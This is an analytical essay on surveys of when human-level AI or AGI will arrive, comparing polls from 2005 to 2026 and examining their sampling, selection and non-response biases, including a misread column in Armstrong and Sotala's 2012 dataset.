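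The other late group met at Dartmouth College in July 2006. The AI@50 conference marked 50 years since the summer workshop that launched AI as a field. Its other aims, according to Moor's *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2006), were to assess how far AI had come and where it was going. Attendees took an informal poll of seven questions, including "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% answered "more than 50 years" and 41% answered "never". If "never" counts as later than any date, the median is after 2056, but the results don't show how much later.

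Nobody seems to know how many people took part or who they were. Goertzel and colleagues describe them as a handpicked group of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI, but Luke Muehlhauser, who has written widely on AI forecasts, thinks many were probably college students. He also suspects that some took "every aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness, which would explain at least some of the "never" answers.

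Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their results broadly agreed with Klein's poll and AI@50, and that all three suggested many informed people expected AGI around the middle of the century or sooner. That reading is reasonable for Klein's poll but very hard to defend for AI@50, where at most 18% expected full simulation of human intelligence within 50 years. A few of those who answered "more than 50 years" may have had 2060 in mind, but those who answered "never" were not expecting it at all.

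### How the seven polls compare

Since the polls took place in different years, the wait that people expected is more informative than the date.

| Poll | Who answered | Median date | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 technologists | 2085 | 80 years |
| AI@50, 2006 | Conference attendees, number unknown | After 2056 | More than 50 years |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 online "friends" | 2030–2050 | 23–43 years |
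| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 AGI conference attendees | 2040 (Turing test) | 31 years |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 attendees from mixed fields | 2050 | 39 years |
| AGI-11, 2011 | 60 AGI conference attendees | 2030–2049 | 19–38 years |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | 20 of 37 interviewees | 2035 | About 23 years |

The pattern fits the idea that a group's forecasts depend on why its members came together. People have more reason to attend an AGI conference if they think AGI is achievable fairly soon, while attending an anniversary meeting at Dartmouth or writing about nanotechnology requires no such belief. Müller and Bostrom's later polls also fit, since their AGI attendees gave earlier dates than the people at a conference on the philosophy of AI.

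The table doesn't prove it, though. The two groups that gave the latest dates also answered two of the most demanding questions, one about a functional equivalent of the brain and the other about every aspect of intelligence. An AGI crowd might have given later dates in answer to those questions too.

*Superintelligence reading group 2*, a set of notes for an online discussion, defends using expert surveys despite selection bias. It argues that the bias is probably a few decades at most and runs in a known direction, so surveyed dates can serve as a lower limit on the true wait. This works only where the direction is known. It seems sensible for AGI-09 or AGI-11, but the people at AI@50 may have leaned towards scepticism, and there it would mean treating "more than 50 years" as the earliest plausible date. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, took a harder line and objected to samples that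 consist of whoever attended AI@50 or whomever Robin Hanson happened to ask.

### The 2026 summit poll

The Summit on Existential Security is a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field of existential risk. The organisers ran their poll before the meeting, and the published results cover only the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers.

The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and 73% of respondents gave 2035 or earlier. The median for a 25% chance, which 48 people answered, was 2030. Nobody gave a year after 2045 for a 50% chance, so every answer was earlier than the 2050 median of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel that spring, although the two surveys asked different questions.

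One critic objected in the online discussion that the organisers had invited people partly because they already agreed with a certain set of ideas. The critic said the organisers then gave these guests memos by central figures in that circle to read, polled them, and announced that leaders in AI safety agreed. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another reader listed five camps that the guest list might have neglected, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that two or three of the five were decently represented.

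In their reply, the organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, but they gave reasons to doubt the criticism of the memos. They had recommended some memos at the start but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and some of the recommended ones did badly. They also thought that many people had answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though they admitted they didn't have complete data on this. They said the influence was real but smaller than the critic believed.

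The complaint about memos is the weaker one for the AGI dates. The memos the critic had in mind promoted concern about people using AI to seize power, which could well have affected answers about where to spend money. It is much less obvious why they would have changed anyone's predicted year for AGI. The organisers could check by comparing answers given before and after the memos came out.

The complaint about invitations is harder to answer. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to build a career around its dangers, and people who worry mostly about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and move in other circles. Neither would be likely to be invited or to accept. The guest list therefore favoured people who expect AGI early, even if the organisers never considered timing when they drew it up.

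### The 2026 national security poll

The second poll of 2026 surveyed national security practitioners. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran it between 30 April and 15 July with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that the think tank sent 350 invitations and 111 people completed the survey, a rate of about 32%. It recruited people through professional networks and then asked participants to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. Everyone who finished could claim $150, and 16 people gave their answers in an interview.

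Of the 111 respondents, 87% had served in the US government, with a median of ten years, and they included retired generals and former White House officials. But 93% had also worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55% listed technology or technology policy as an area of expertise. They therefore reflect the part of the security establishment that already deals with AI more than the establishment as a whole.

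The survey defined "AGI-like systems" as future AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains". The median best guess for their arrival was 2032, with 63% of respondents expecting them by that year and 80% by 2035. The median for the step from there to "ASI-like" systems, which would significantly surpass humans in all domains, was 2038, though twenty people said that step would never happen. At the launch, Mariami Tkeshelashvili said that most respondents expected AGI-like systems "within a few very short years" (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). That slightly overstates the results, since the median was six years away and one person in five did not expect such systems by 2035.

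The definition mentions neither cost nor physical work, so one respondent could have imagined a system that runs a factory, and another a chatbot that passes every professional exam. Some also struggled with the format. Seventeen people gave their 10%, 50% and 90% years in an impossible order, and another two gave them exactly backwards. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reversed the two backwards sets. For the other 17, they kept only the middle year, which is reasonable but leaves some doubtful answers in the median.

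In the foreword, the head of the institute and a retired general present the sample size as a guard against bias in either direction. Sample size can't provide that protection, because inviting more people through the same networks would bring in more people with the same outlook. According to the report's more careful section on limitations, the sample may contain too many people who see AI as an important policy issue.

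Snowball sampling also makes 111 answers worth less than 111 separate ones. If people come in groups of $m$ acquaintances whose forecasts have a correlation of $c$ within each group, $n$ answers carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,c}$$

independent answers. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, both invented numbers, the 111 respondents would count as about 50. This affects only the random error, not any lean that the groups share.

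### What agreement within a group can mean

The summit guests and the security practitioners gave medians only a year apart. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues noticed a similar match between their respondents and professional forecasters, and took it as a sign that AI had made a leap large enough for different groups to see. Agreement can come from shared, excellent evidence, as when astronomers agree on the date of the next eclipse. But the summit guests and security practitioners may also have given similar answers because both had just watched AI improve quickly. The security survey opened right after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities.

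The comparison with forecasters is weak, however. It relies on a model from the AI Futures Project, which is known for early dates, and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. That question is about "weakly general" AI, which sounds much easier to achieve than human-level intelligence in all domains. Two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel gave 2050 that spring. The panelists could see the same public evidence, and if it pointed clearly to the early 2030s, a gap of 17 or 18 years would be surprising, even allowing for the different definitions.

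Selection can also make people seem to agree closely when they haven't shared any evidence or spoken to each other, because it narrows the range of opinion as well as moving the average. In the invented population, where expected waits have a mean of 50 years and a standard deviation of 20, the middle half of people expect to wait between about 37 and 63 years. If only the 10% with the shortest expected waits attend a conference, the middle half of the attendees expect to wait between 11 and 21 years.

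Weak selection works differently. With the same symbols as in the formula for the shift, and writing $a$ for $\varphi(z)/q$, the standard deviation among those selected is

$$\sigma_{\text{selected}}=\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2\,a\,(a-z)}$$

The spread of forecasts falls from 20 years to about 8 if outlook and attendance are perfectly correlated, but only to just over 19 if the correlation is 0.3. Even that weak correlation makes the average forecast about 10 years earlier, so a group can have a badly skewed average and still look about as divided as everyone else. If a group agrees very closely, either the selection was strong or something else also narrowed the spread.

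One possibility is that many people start from a forecast they have read, since few work out a date for human-level AI from scratch. If everyone in the invented population moves halfway towards the same published forecast, the standard deviation drops from 20 years to 10, and half of any error in that forecast passes into the group's average. Polling more of the forecast's readers wouldn't remove that error. People in AI policy and AI safety read many of the same forecasts, so this could partly explain why the two polls of 2026 match.

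Readers argued about how unusual the narrow range of the summit results was. One compared it with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the middle half of the answers for full automation ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120, and attributed the difference mainly to who had taken part. Another thought much of the difference arose because the summit asked about 90% of jobs instead of all of them.

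The summit group's range is narrow partly because the dates are near. Measured from 2026, the middle half of the group expected to wait 5 to 10 years, so the later end is twice the earlier. At the Oxford conference in 2011, the same range was 29 to 69 years, a ratio of about 2.4. By this measure, the summit guests agreed only slightly more closely than a mixed crowd had 15 years before. In the 2023 survey the ratio was more than four, which could reflect a much broader sample, a harder definition or both.

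### Using the polls to describe a group

None of these polls is strong evidence of when human-level AI will arrive, but they can show what particular people are planning for. At the summit, people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of AI systems taking over by themselves, while those with later dates leaned towards spending less. That finding is useful for understanding how the field sets its priorities, whichever group turns out to be right. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues said they surveyed security officials because the officials' decisions depend on what they believe about AI.

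To measure how a group's views change, a poll has to ask the same people the same question again. Goertzel could have come close to this when he polled attendees at one AGI conference in 2009 and at another in 2011. But the first poll asked about specific milestones, while the second let respondents use their own definitions of AGI, so we can't tell whether attendees' views had changed.

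## Early comparisons of AGI researchers, other AI researchers and outsiders

Most of the small polls from 2005 to 2012 surveyed a single group, and they asked different questions, so they can't show how far AGI researchers differ from other people. Two other sources from those years are more useful: a collection of public predictions going back to 1950, and a poll in which Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. In both, AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, by 18 years in the collection and 10 in the poll. The first analysis of the collection reported no difference between experts and non-experts, but that result came from misreading a spreadsheet.

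### The misread column

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 predictions about AI for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used those 95 in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* to test whether experts predict differently from everyone else.

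Stuart Armstrong first turned every statement into a single date. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, the year by which they put the chance at 50% if they gave one, and the median if the entry summarised several experts. He left the date unchanged for the few statements about machines below or far above human level.

The paper then compares 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 (34%) of the expert predictions and 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. Graphs of how long each group expected to wait looked almost identical. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that experts added anything, though they allowed that experts might still prove more accurate.

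Two years later, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated the finding in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They also reported that, excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Even with the right labels, those figures couldn't have shown whether the two groups predicted similar dates, because a standard deviation measures only how widely dates scatter, and two groups with the same scatter can still be decades apart on average.

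However, the expert and non-expert labels were wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet has no column for whether a person was an expert. It has a column for how each person reached their prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "outside view", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions are labelled "expert authority" and 33 aren't. Sotala thought this column must have been mistaken for a list of experts, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on an error.

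"Expert authority" seems to have covered predictions by experts who gave no reasons and predictions by non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who argued for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who passed on researchers' opinions counted as an expert. The non-experts included Ben Goertzel, who helped run the AGI conference polls, and the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Kevin Warwick. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach were among the experts. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each had entries in both groups. Grace remarked that this overlap makes the agreement between the groups less surprising.

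Mislabelling makes two groups look more alike than they are. If a share $a$ of the supposed experts are really non-experts, a share $b$ of the supposed non-experts are really experts, and the true gap between the group averages is $D$, then

$$\text{observed gap}=(1-a-b)\,D$$

Grace counted only about ten obviously wrong entries among the 95, though another 30 looked doubtful for other reasons. If two of the ten are among the 62 supposed experts and eight among the 33 supposed non-experts, which is roughly how the named cases divide, the observed gap would be 73% of the true one. A true difference of 18 years would then appear as 13. Unless many of the 30 doubtful entries are also in the wrong group, the misread column probably isn't the only reason the two groups looked alike.

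The 2012 finding no longer provides any evidence about experts and non-experts. The column does show that predictions resting on unexplained expert judgement look much like all the others. Grace found this unsurprising, because the same person may give reasons on one occasion and not on the next. Kurzweil's date, for example, hardly depends on whether he mentions trends in computer hardware.

The parts of the paper that don't use the column still hold. Over a third of all 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to doubt experts. People become good at a judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody who forecasts human-level AI gets that feedback. This is a reason to distrust every group's dates, but it doesn't imply that the groups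 agree.

### The predictions regrouped

AI Impacts had meanwhile edited the same collection for its own use. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, it removed duplicates, survey summaries, entries that weren't about general AI and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added some predictions it knew were missing, and ended up with 65.

AI Impacts also changed how predictions were converted into dates. Under Armstrong's rules, "within about 100 years" could count as a range and be recorded as 50 years, while "in about 100 years" was recorded as 100, although the two speakers probably meant much the same. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist. But someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is then recorded as predicting 3000, even if they expect it much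 earlier. The recorded dates are therefore upper limits on the years by which people actually gave AI a 50% chance of existing. The median of the edited collection was 2030 under Armstrong's method and 2037 under the new one.

The most useful change was to replace the two categories with four. These are the medians for predictions made since 2000, from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*:

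| Group | Number of predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is the best supported, though not by much. About 85% of the AGI researchers, which must mean 11 of the 13, gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. If the two groups held the same range of views, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% to 6% of the time.

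The other two medians are almost useless as measurements. If you draw six predictions at random from a larger group, you can be 97% sure that the group's median lies between the earliest and the latest of the six, but only 78% sure that it lies between the second and the fifth. When AI Impacts itself compares the collection with surveys, it uses 2062 as the median for "others", 39 years earlier than the figure in the table.

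The sorting was also rough. In the 2015 post on AGI researchers' early dates, Grace explained that a colleague named Paul had done it quickly, using his own knowledge of the field and some web searches. He didn't think he had looked at the dates first, but he probably knew some of them already. The rough sorting matters most for the futurists. Grace suspected that Paul might have classed people as futurists partly because they sounded confident about future technology. If so, the 70-year gap between futurists and "others" partly reflects how he sorted them.

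The predictions were also made over a period of at least 12 years. If people always expect AI in about 30 years, someone making a prediction in 2002 would say 2032 and someone making one in 2012 would say 2042, even though both expect the same wait. AI Impacts hadn't checked whether the AGI researchers' predictions were older than the rest. If they were, timing would explain some of the 18-year gap. If they were newer, the real gap would be wider.

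Comparing predicted waits instead of predicted dates avoids this problem. Armstrong did this in a new comparison, which Grace published with the correction to the faulty one. The percentages are only possible for groups of certain sizes, which the table includes. Three of the four groups are larger than in the table of predictions since 2000, so Armstrong seems to have included older predictions. The AGI group is the same size because the collection has no predictions by AGI researchers from before 2000.

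| Group | Implied number of predictions | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 22 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 15 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 8 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 58 | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers still predict earlier dates than other AI researchers, so timing can't fully explain the gap. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the 13% for "others" comes from a single prediction. He thought every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away.

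The table also suggests that the experts and non-experts of 2012 looked so similar because each side combined a group with early predictions and a group with late ones. Among the two groups of researchers together, 13 of 35 (37%) expected AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 8 of 23 (35%) among futurists and others. So even with everyone in the right category, a comparison of experts with non-experts would have found almost no difference on this measure. There would have been some difference in the longest predictions, with 17% of the researchers and 30% of the rest expecting to wait more than 75 years.

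### Researchers who speak up and researchers who are asked

Everyone in the collection had chosen to make a public prediction or agreed to publish one. A reader of Armstrong's first account of the data, the blog post *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?*, suggested separating such people, who probably lean towards early dates, from those who had only answered a survey.

Michie's 1972 poll is an early example of the difference. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post Armstrong wrote on Sotala's behalf, lists 63 of the answers. One expected adult-level AI in ten years, 16 in 20 years, 20 in 50 years and 26 in more than 50 years. The median answer was 50 years, or about 2022. By contrast, the seven AI researchers in the collection who made public predictions before 2000 had a median of 1988, according to AI Impacts.

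Michie offered only a few widely spaced options, and seven public predictions are a very small sample. Still, rounding is unlikely to explain a gap of over 30 years. Sotala took the gap as some evidence that most experts expect AI later than those who volunteer a date. It also means that the field's early reputation for wild optimism may come largely from a handful of people. The 2012 analysis couldn't have shown this gap because it counted each survey as a single prediction.

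### One questionnaire for four groups

Müller and Bostrom's poll avoids several of these problems. Everyone got the same definition of human-level AI and the same questions, and all four groups answered within about six months of each other.

Müller had organised the Philosophy and Theory of AI conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011, and its attendees received the questionnaire more than a year later. The AGI group heard about the poll at two Oxford conferences in December 2012, one organised and the other hosted by Müller and Bostrom, and received it about ten days afterwards. The Greek researchers got it through their association's mailing list. For the fourth group, Müller and Bostrom used Microsoft's academic search engine to identify the 100 living authors with the most citations in AI, then looked up their email addresses. Every group got up to two reminders.

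| Group | Response rate | Median year, 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Most cited authors | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Greek AI association | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| All answers | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Response rates were higher in the groups that knew the pollsters better. The two conference groups had been guests at their events, while most of the Greek researchers and highly cited authors had probably never heard of them.

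The groups hardly disagree about the earliest plausible dates. All four medians for a 10% chance fall within four years of each other, and the Greek researchers' is the earliest. The AGI attendees stand out mainly at 50%, where their median is eight to ten years earlier than the other groups'. At 90%, it is only five years earlier than the most cited authors'. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the most cited authors a 50% median of 2040, the same as the AGI attendees, whereas the original paper has 2050, so readers who rely on the summary will miss most of this pattern.

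People usually quote the pooled date of 2040, which is also the AGI attendees' median. The AGI attendees were 20% of the people invited but gave 42% of the answers, while the Greek researchers were 46% of those invited and gave 15%. A plain average of the four group medians is 2047, and weighting them by the number of people invited gives 2048. Averages of medians are crude, but they show that the pooled date is about seven years earlier because of who replied.

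Weighting the four medians by the number of answers received still gives 2045, later than the pooled median. This is probably because people favour round years. If many answers are exactly 2040 or 2050, the median jumps from one to the other rather than falling in between. This also makes the ten-year gap between groups less precise than it looks.

The 170 answers came from somewhat fewer than 170 people, because several people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent each of them one questionnaire but counted the answer in each of their groups. This should make the groups look slightly more alike.

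In 2017 the blog Slate Star Codex welcomed a newer survey of AI researchers because, unlike this one, it didn't oversample people at "weird futurist conferences". The criticism of the sampling is fair, since the two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 answers. "Futurist" is a less fair description of the AGI attendees, the vast majority of whom did technical work. Leaving out both groups would move the date to about 2050, roughly a decade later.

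### The people who didn't answer

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who considered human-level AI unlikely, or thought the idea confused, would ignore the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

Müller and Bostrom therefore picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the Thessaloniki conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and emailed them personally to press for an answer. Three responded. The two highly cited authors gave earlier dates than their group, with 50% years averaging about 2025. The conference attendee's 50% year was later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. The exact year is unclear, because the published difference from the mean implies 2083, while the difference from the median implies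 2103. Müller and Bostrom warned that the sample was too small for a confident judgement, but said they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected human-level AI later.

Three answers can't do much to ease that worry. One was later than its group's median. Even if 80% of all the non-respondents would have given a later date than their group's median, which would be a severe bias, three random answers would include at most one late date about 10% of the time. If the share were 70%, this would happen 22% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the share of late dates, based on one out of three, runs from about 1% to 91%.

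The three weren't a random sample of the non-respondents, either. The other 25 didn't respond even under personal pressure, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's view would presumably be among them. The check does show that not all non-respondents expected a very late date, since two of the three clearly didn't.

The response rates put a firmer limit on the possible bias from non-response, but only for the AGI attendees. If all 39 who did not reply would have given later dates than the 72 who did, the median of all 111 would still be one of the recorded dates, the 56th earliest of the 72. A median has this protection only when more than half the group replies, and the Thessaloniki group, at 49%, just misses it. The results for the most cited authors, the best-known experts in the poll, are among the least secure. Of these 100 authors, 71 did not reply, and if all of them expected AI later than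 their colleagues, the true median could be almost any later date.

Without sceptics such as Dreyfus, a poll might also lack some of its better judges. Armstrong and colleagues reviewed Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI research and classed him as an intelligent outsider with no background in AI. They found many of his criticisms strikingly accurate, including his prediction that the optimism of the day would fade. His success is a reason to include outsiders in the sample, though one famous case doesn't show that they are better forecasters in general.

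Who sends the questionnaire may matter as well. Müller and Bostrom told the people they invited that Bostrom would use the results in a book called *Superintelligence*, which probably didn't appeal to those who found the subject silly, although they asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise misguided. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who objected to the attention Bostrom's book was getting, asked Fellows of a leading AI association when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 answers, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never".

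Etzioni presented this as a refutation of Bostrom. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the two polls agreed. More than half of the earlier respondents had thought it would take over 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of human-level AI, and superintelligence is harder to achieve. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" himself and didn't regard that as dismissing the risk. Bostrom also thought the medians in his own poll gave too little weight to late dates.

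They are right about the dates, but the "never" answers are harder to reconcile. A quarter of Etzioni's respondents chose "never", compared with 4% of Müller and Bostrom's for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Etzioni's question about superintelligence explains some of this difference, since someone may expect human-level AI but think superintelligence is impossible. The rest could come from sceptics who ignored Müller and Bostrom's poll but were willing to answer Etzioni's, which is the bias Müller and Bostrom had looked for with their 28 emails.

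### Two decades or one

In the public predictions, the median is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, a gap of 18 years. In the poll, the medians are 2040 and 2050, a gap of 10 years. The gap is smaller in the poll almost entirely because the AGI researchers' median is seven years later.

This is what you'd expect if bold AGI researchers publish their dates and cautious ones keep quiet. The poll reached 65% of the people at two AGI conferences, including many who had presumably never made a public prediction. The other polls support this explanation only partly. In AI Impacts' comparison, attendees of the AGI-09 conference gave a date seven years later than AGI researchers' public statements, but the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed gave a date two years earlier than those statements.

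Timing could have the same effect. Many of the public predictions were made several years before the poll, and if people always expected the same wait, those predictions would give correspondingly earlier dates. But this should apply to both groups, and other AI researchers show no such shift. The shift could be hidden if their public dates were too late for some other reason, such as the practice of recording "AI will exist by 2100" as 2100.

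A shared questionnaire doesn't seem to explain the poll's smaller gap. Kruel also sent everyone the same questions, and AI Impacts gives medians of 2031 for his AGI researchers and 2062 for his other AI researchers, a gap of 31 years. These groups had only 10 and 13 people, respectively, and some of the interviews are also in the collection of public predictions, so this isn't an independent third measurement. But Kruel's results make it hard to argue that the true gap must be close to ten years because the poll was better designed. Non-response could also have shrunk the poll's gap, if the highly cited authors and Greek researchers who didn't reply were more sceptical than those who did.

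Neither source was designed to separate bias from knowledge, but some details bear on the question. The most cited authors gave a date of 2050, while the Thessaloniki attendees, who mostly did no technical work and were often critical of big claims about AI, gave 2048. If being close to AI research brought people's dates forward, the most cited authors should have given the earlier date. General expertise in AI made no visible difference, and the early group differed from the others in its commitment to AGI.

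This counts against the idea that the people building AI are the first to know it is approaching and that others learn it from them, but the evidence may be weak for two reasons. The Thessaloniki median might have been later if Dreyfus and others like him had answered. The most cited authors were also older than the average academic and had built up their citations over their careers, so they may not have been the people closest to the newest work.

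The futurists' forecasts support the same conclusion as the poll. The futurists had no obvious inside knowledge of AI research, yet their median was within two years of the AGI researchers'. If people were labelled correctly, a shared outlook explains this better than shared information does. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from only six people and a loose definition of "futurist".

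Müller and Bostrom also asked people to assume that human-level AI exists and estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass humans within the next 30 years. The median AGI attendee said 90%, while the medians of the other three groups ranged from 50% to 60%. Inside knowledge should have helped much less on this question, because in 2012 nobody had experience of what follows human-level AI. The AGI attendees may have thought about the question for longer, but they were also much keener on one speculative route. Among them, 46% named copying a whole human brain into software as a promising approach, compared with none of the most cited authors. People who share that many unusual opinions probably had a lot in common before they registered for the conference.

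## Surveys of authors at the main AI conferences and journals

Müller and Bostrom's pooled date depended on which four groups they chose to poll. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts avoided that problem by inviting people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Rewording the question changed the date by decades, while the known differences between those who answered in 2023 and those who didn't would probably change it by only a year or so.

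### From a list of names to a sample

A sampling frame replaces an organiser's judgement about who counts as an expert with a rule that other people can check. To be eligible for the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, a person had to have published in 2022 at one of six venues: the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, or the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The two earlier surveys covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at those conferences.

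Choosing the venues still requires judgement. The author lists miss researchers at AI companies who don't publish, some of whom presumably work on the most advanced systems. They also give a doctoral student with one co-authored paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years.

Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Of the 18,459 people they could reach, 2,778 answered, which gives the 15% response rate. Those who answered made up about 13% of all the names collected.

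The team described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to attract people whatever their opinions. They sent an announcement in advance and at least four reminders, and they paid $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. They had first tested the payment by offering it to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a page of replies to critics, the team also had test respondents say aloud what they thought the questions meant.

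AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon". Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Its forecasts are now three years old, and researchers' views may have changed considerably since. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions are too different to measure a change, and neither is about timing.

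### Who answered

Grace and colleagues had a list of the people they had contacted, so they could look up those who hadn't answered. They compared public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents.

| Group | How likely they were to take part | Difference in HLMI date |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | None reported |
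| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | None reported |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely as average | None reported |
| Researchers from Asia | 84% as likely as average | 11 years earlier |

Women did expect less extreme outcomes from HLMI, both good and bad. They were only about a tenth of either sample, so their absence can't have had much effect on the overall results.

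The Asian group matters most for timing. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and gave a region. If they had responded at the average rate, they would have made up about 46%. Multiplying the missing seven percentage points by the 11-year difference gives a correction of about 0.8 years towards an earlier date.

The shortage of industry researchers wouldn't matter much more, unless their views differed greatly from academics'. If they made up 30% of non-respondents but 18% of respondents, and expected human-level AI ten years sooner than academics did, including them in the right proportion would bring the average forward by about a year.

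Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citations or time in the field on HLMI dates, but those two comparisons were small, with a few hundred people split into quarters of 36 to 65. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 40 years, the averages of two groups of 50 would have to differ by about 16 years for the difference to be significant. The finding rules out a huge gap between junior and senior researchers, but it could easily have missed a gap of ten years.

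A more direct worry is that people with strong views about human-level AI may have been more likely to answer. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Suppose these people were three times as likely to take part as others and expected HLMI 20 years sooner. They would then make up under 3% of the researchers on the list, and their overrepresentation among respondents would make the average date about one year too early.

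This doesn't settle the matter, because the other 92% could also lean one way, and the lookup of non-respondents couldn't detect that.

In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined, and twelve out of tens of thousands used it. Two gave reasons connected with their opinions, including a worry that such surveys draw attention away from existing problems and towards long-term risks. AI Impacts suggests that something like 10% of non-respondents might have such motives, though it thinks the true share is probably lower. If 10% did, and they expected human-level AI 40 years later than other researchers did, their absence would make the average date 3.4 years too early. But twelve answers from people who chose to reply can't support any precise figure.

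### People who left partway through

The team gave each person only a random selection of questions to keep the survey short, which is why there are 1,714 usable answers for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Some critics have read the small number of answers to certain questions as a sign that respondents gave up or refused, but on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Even the question people skipped most often, about the year in which machines could do an AI researcher's job, had a response rate of 90%.

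In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey, compared with only 73% in 2022, which leaves more room for bias in the 2022 results. The timing questions seem to have been mostly unaffected. In both years, 62% of respondents gave usable HLMI answers, while 27% gave usable FAOL answers in 2022 and 28% in 2023. If many people had left before the timing questions in 2022, those shares should have been clearly lower than in 2023.

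Another 492 people, about 15% of everyone who opened the 2023 survey, left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages of questions before they had to answer one. Some may have left because of what they read, which the completion figures don't capture.

### A check on risk, not on dates

The median respondent in 2023 put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Critics suspected that worried researchers had been more likely to take part. In its best-known defence of the survey, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. People with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it.

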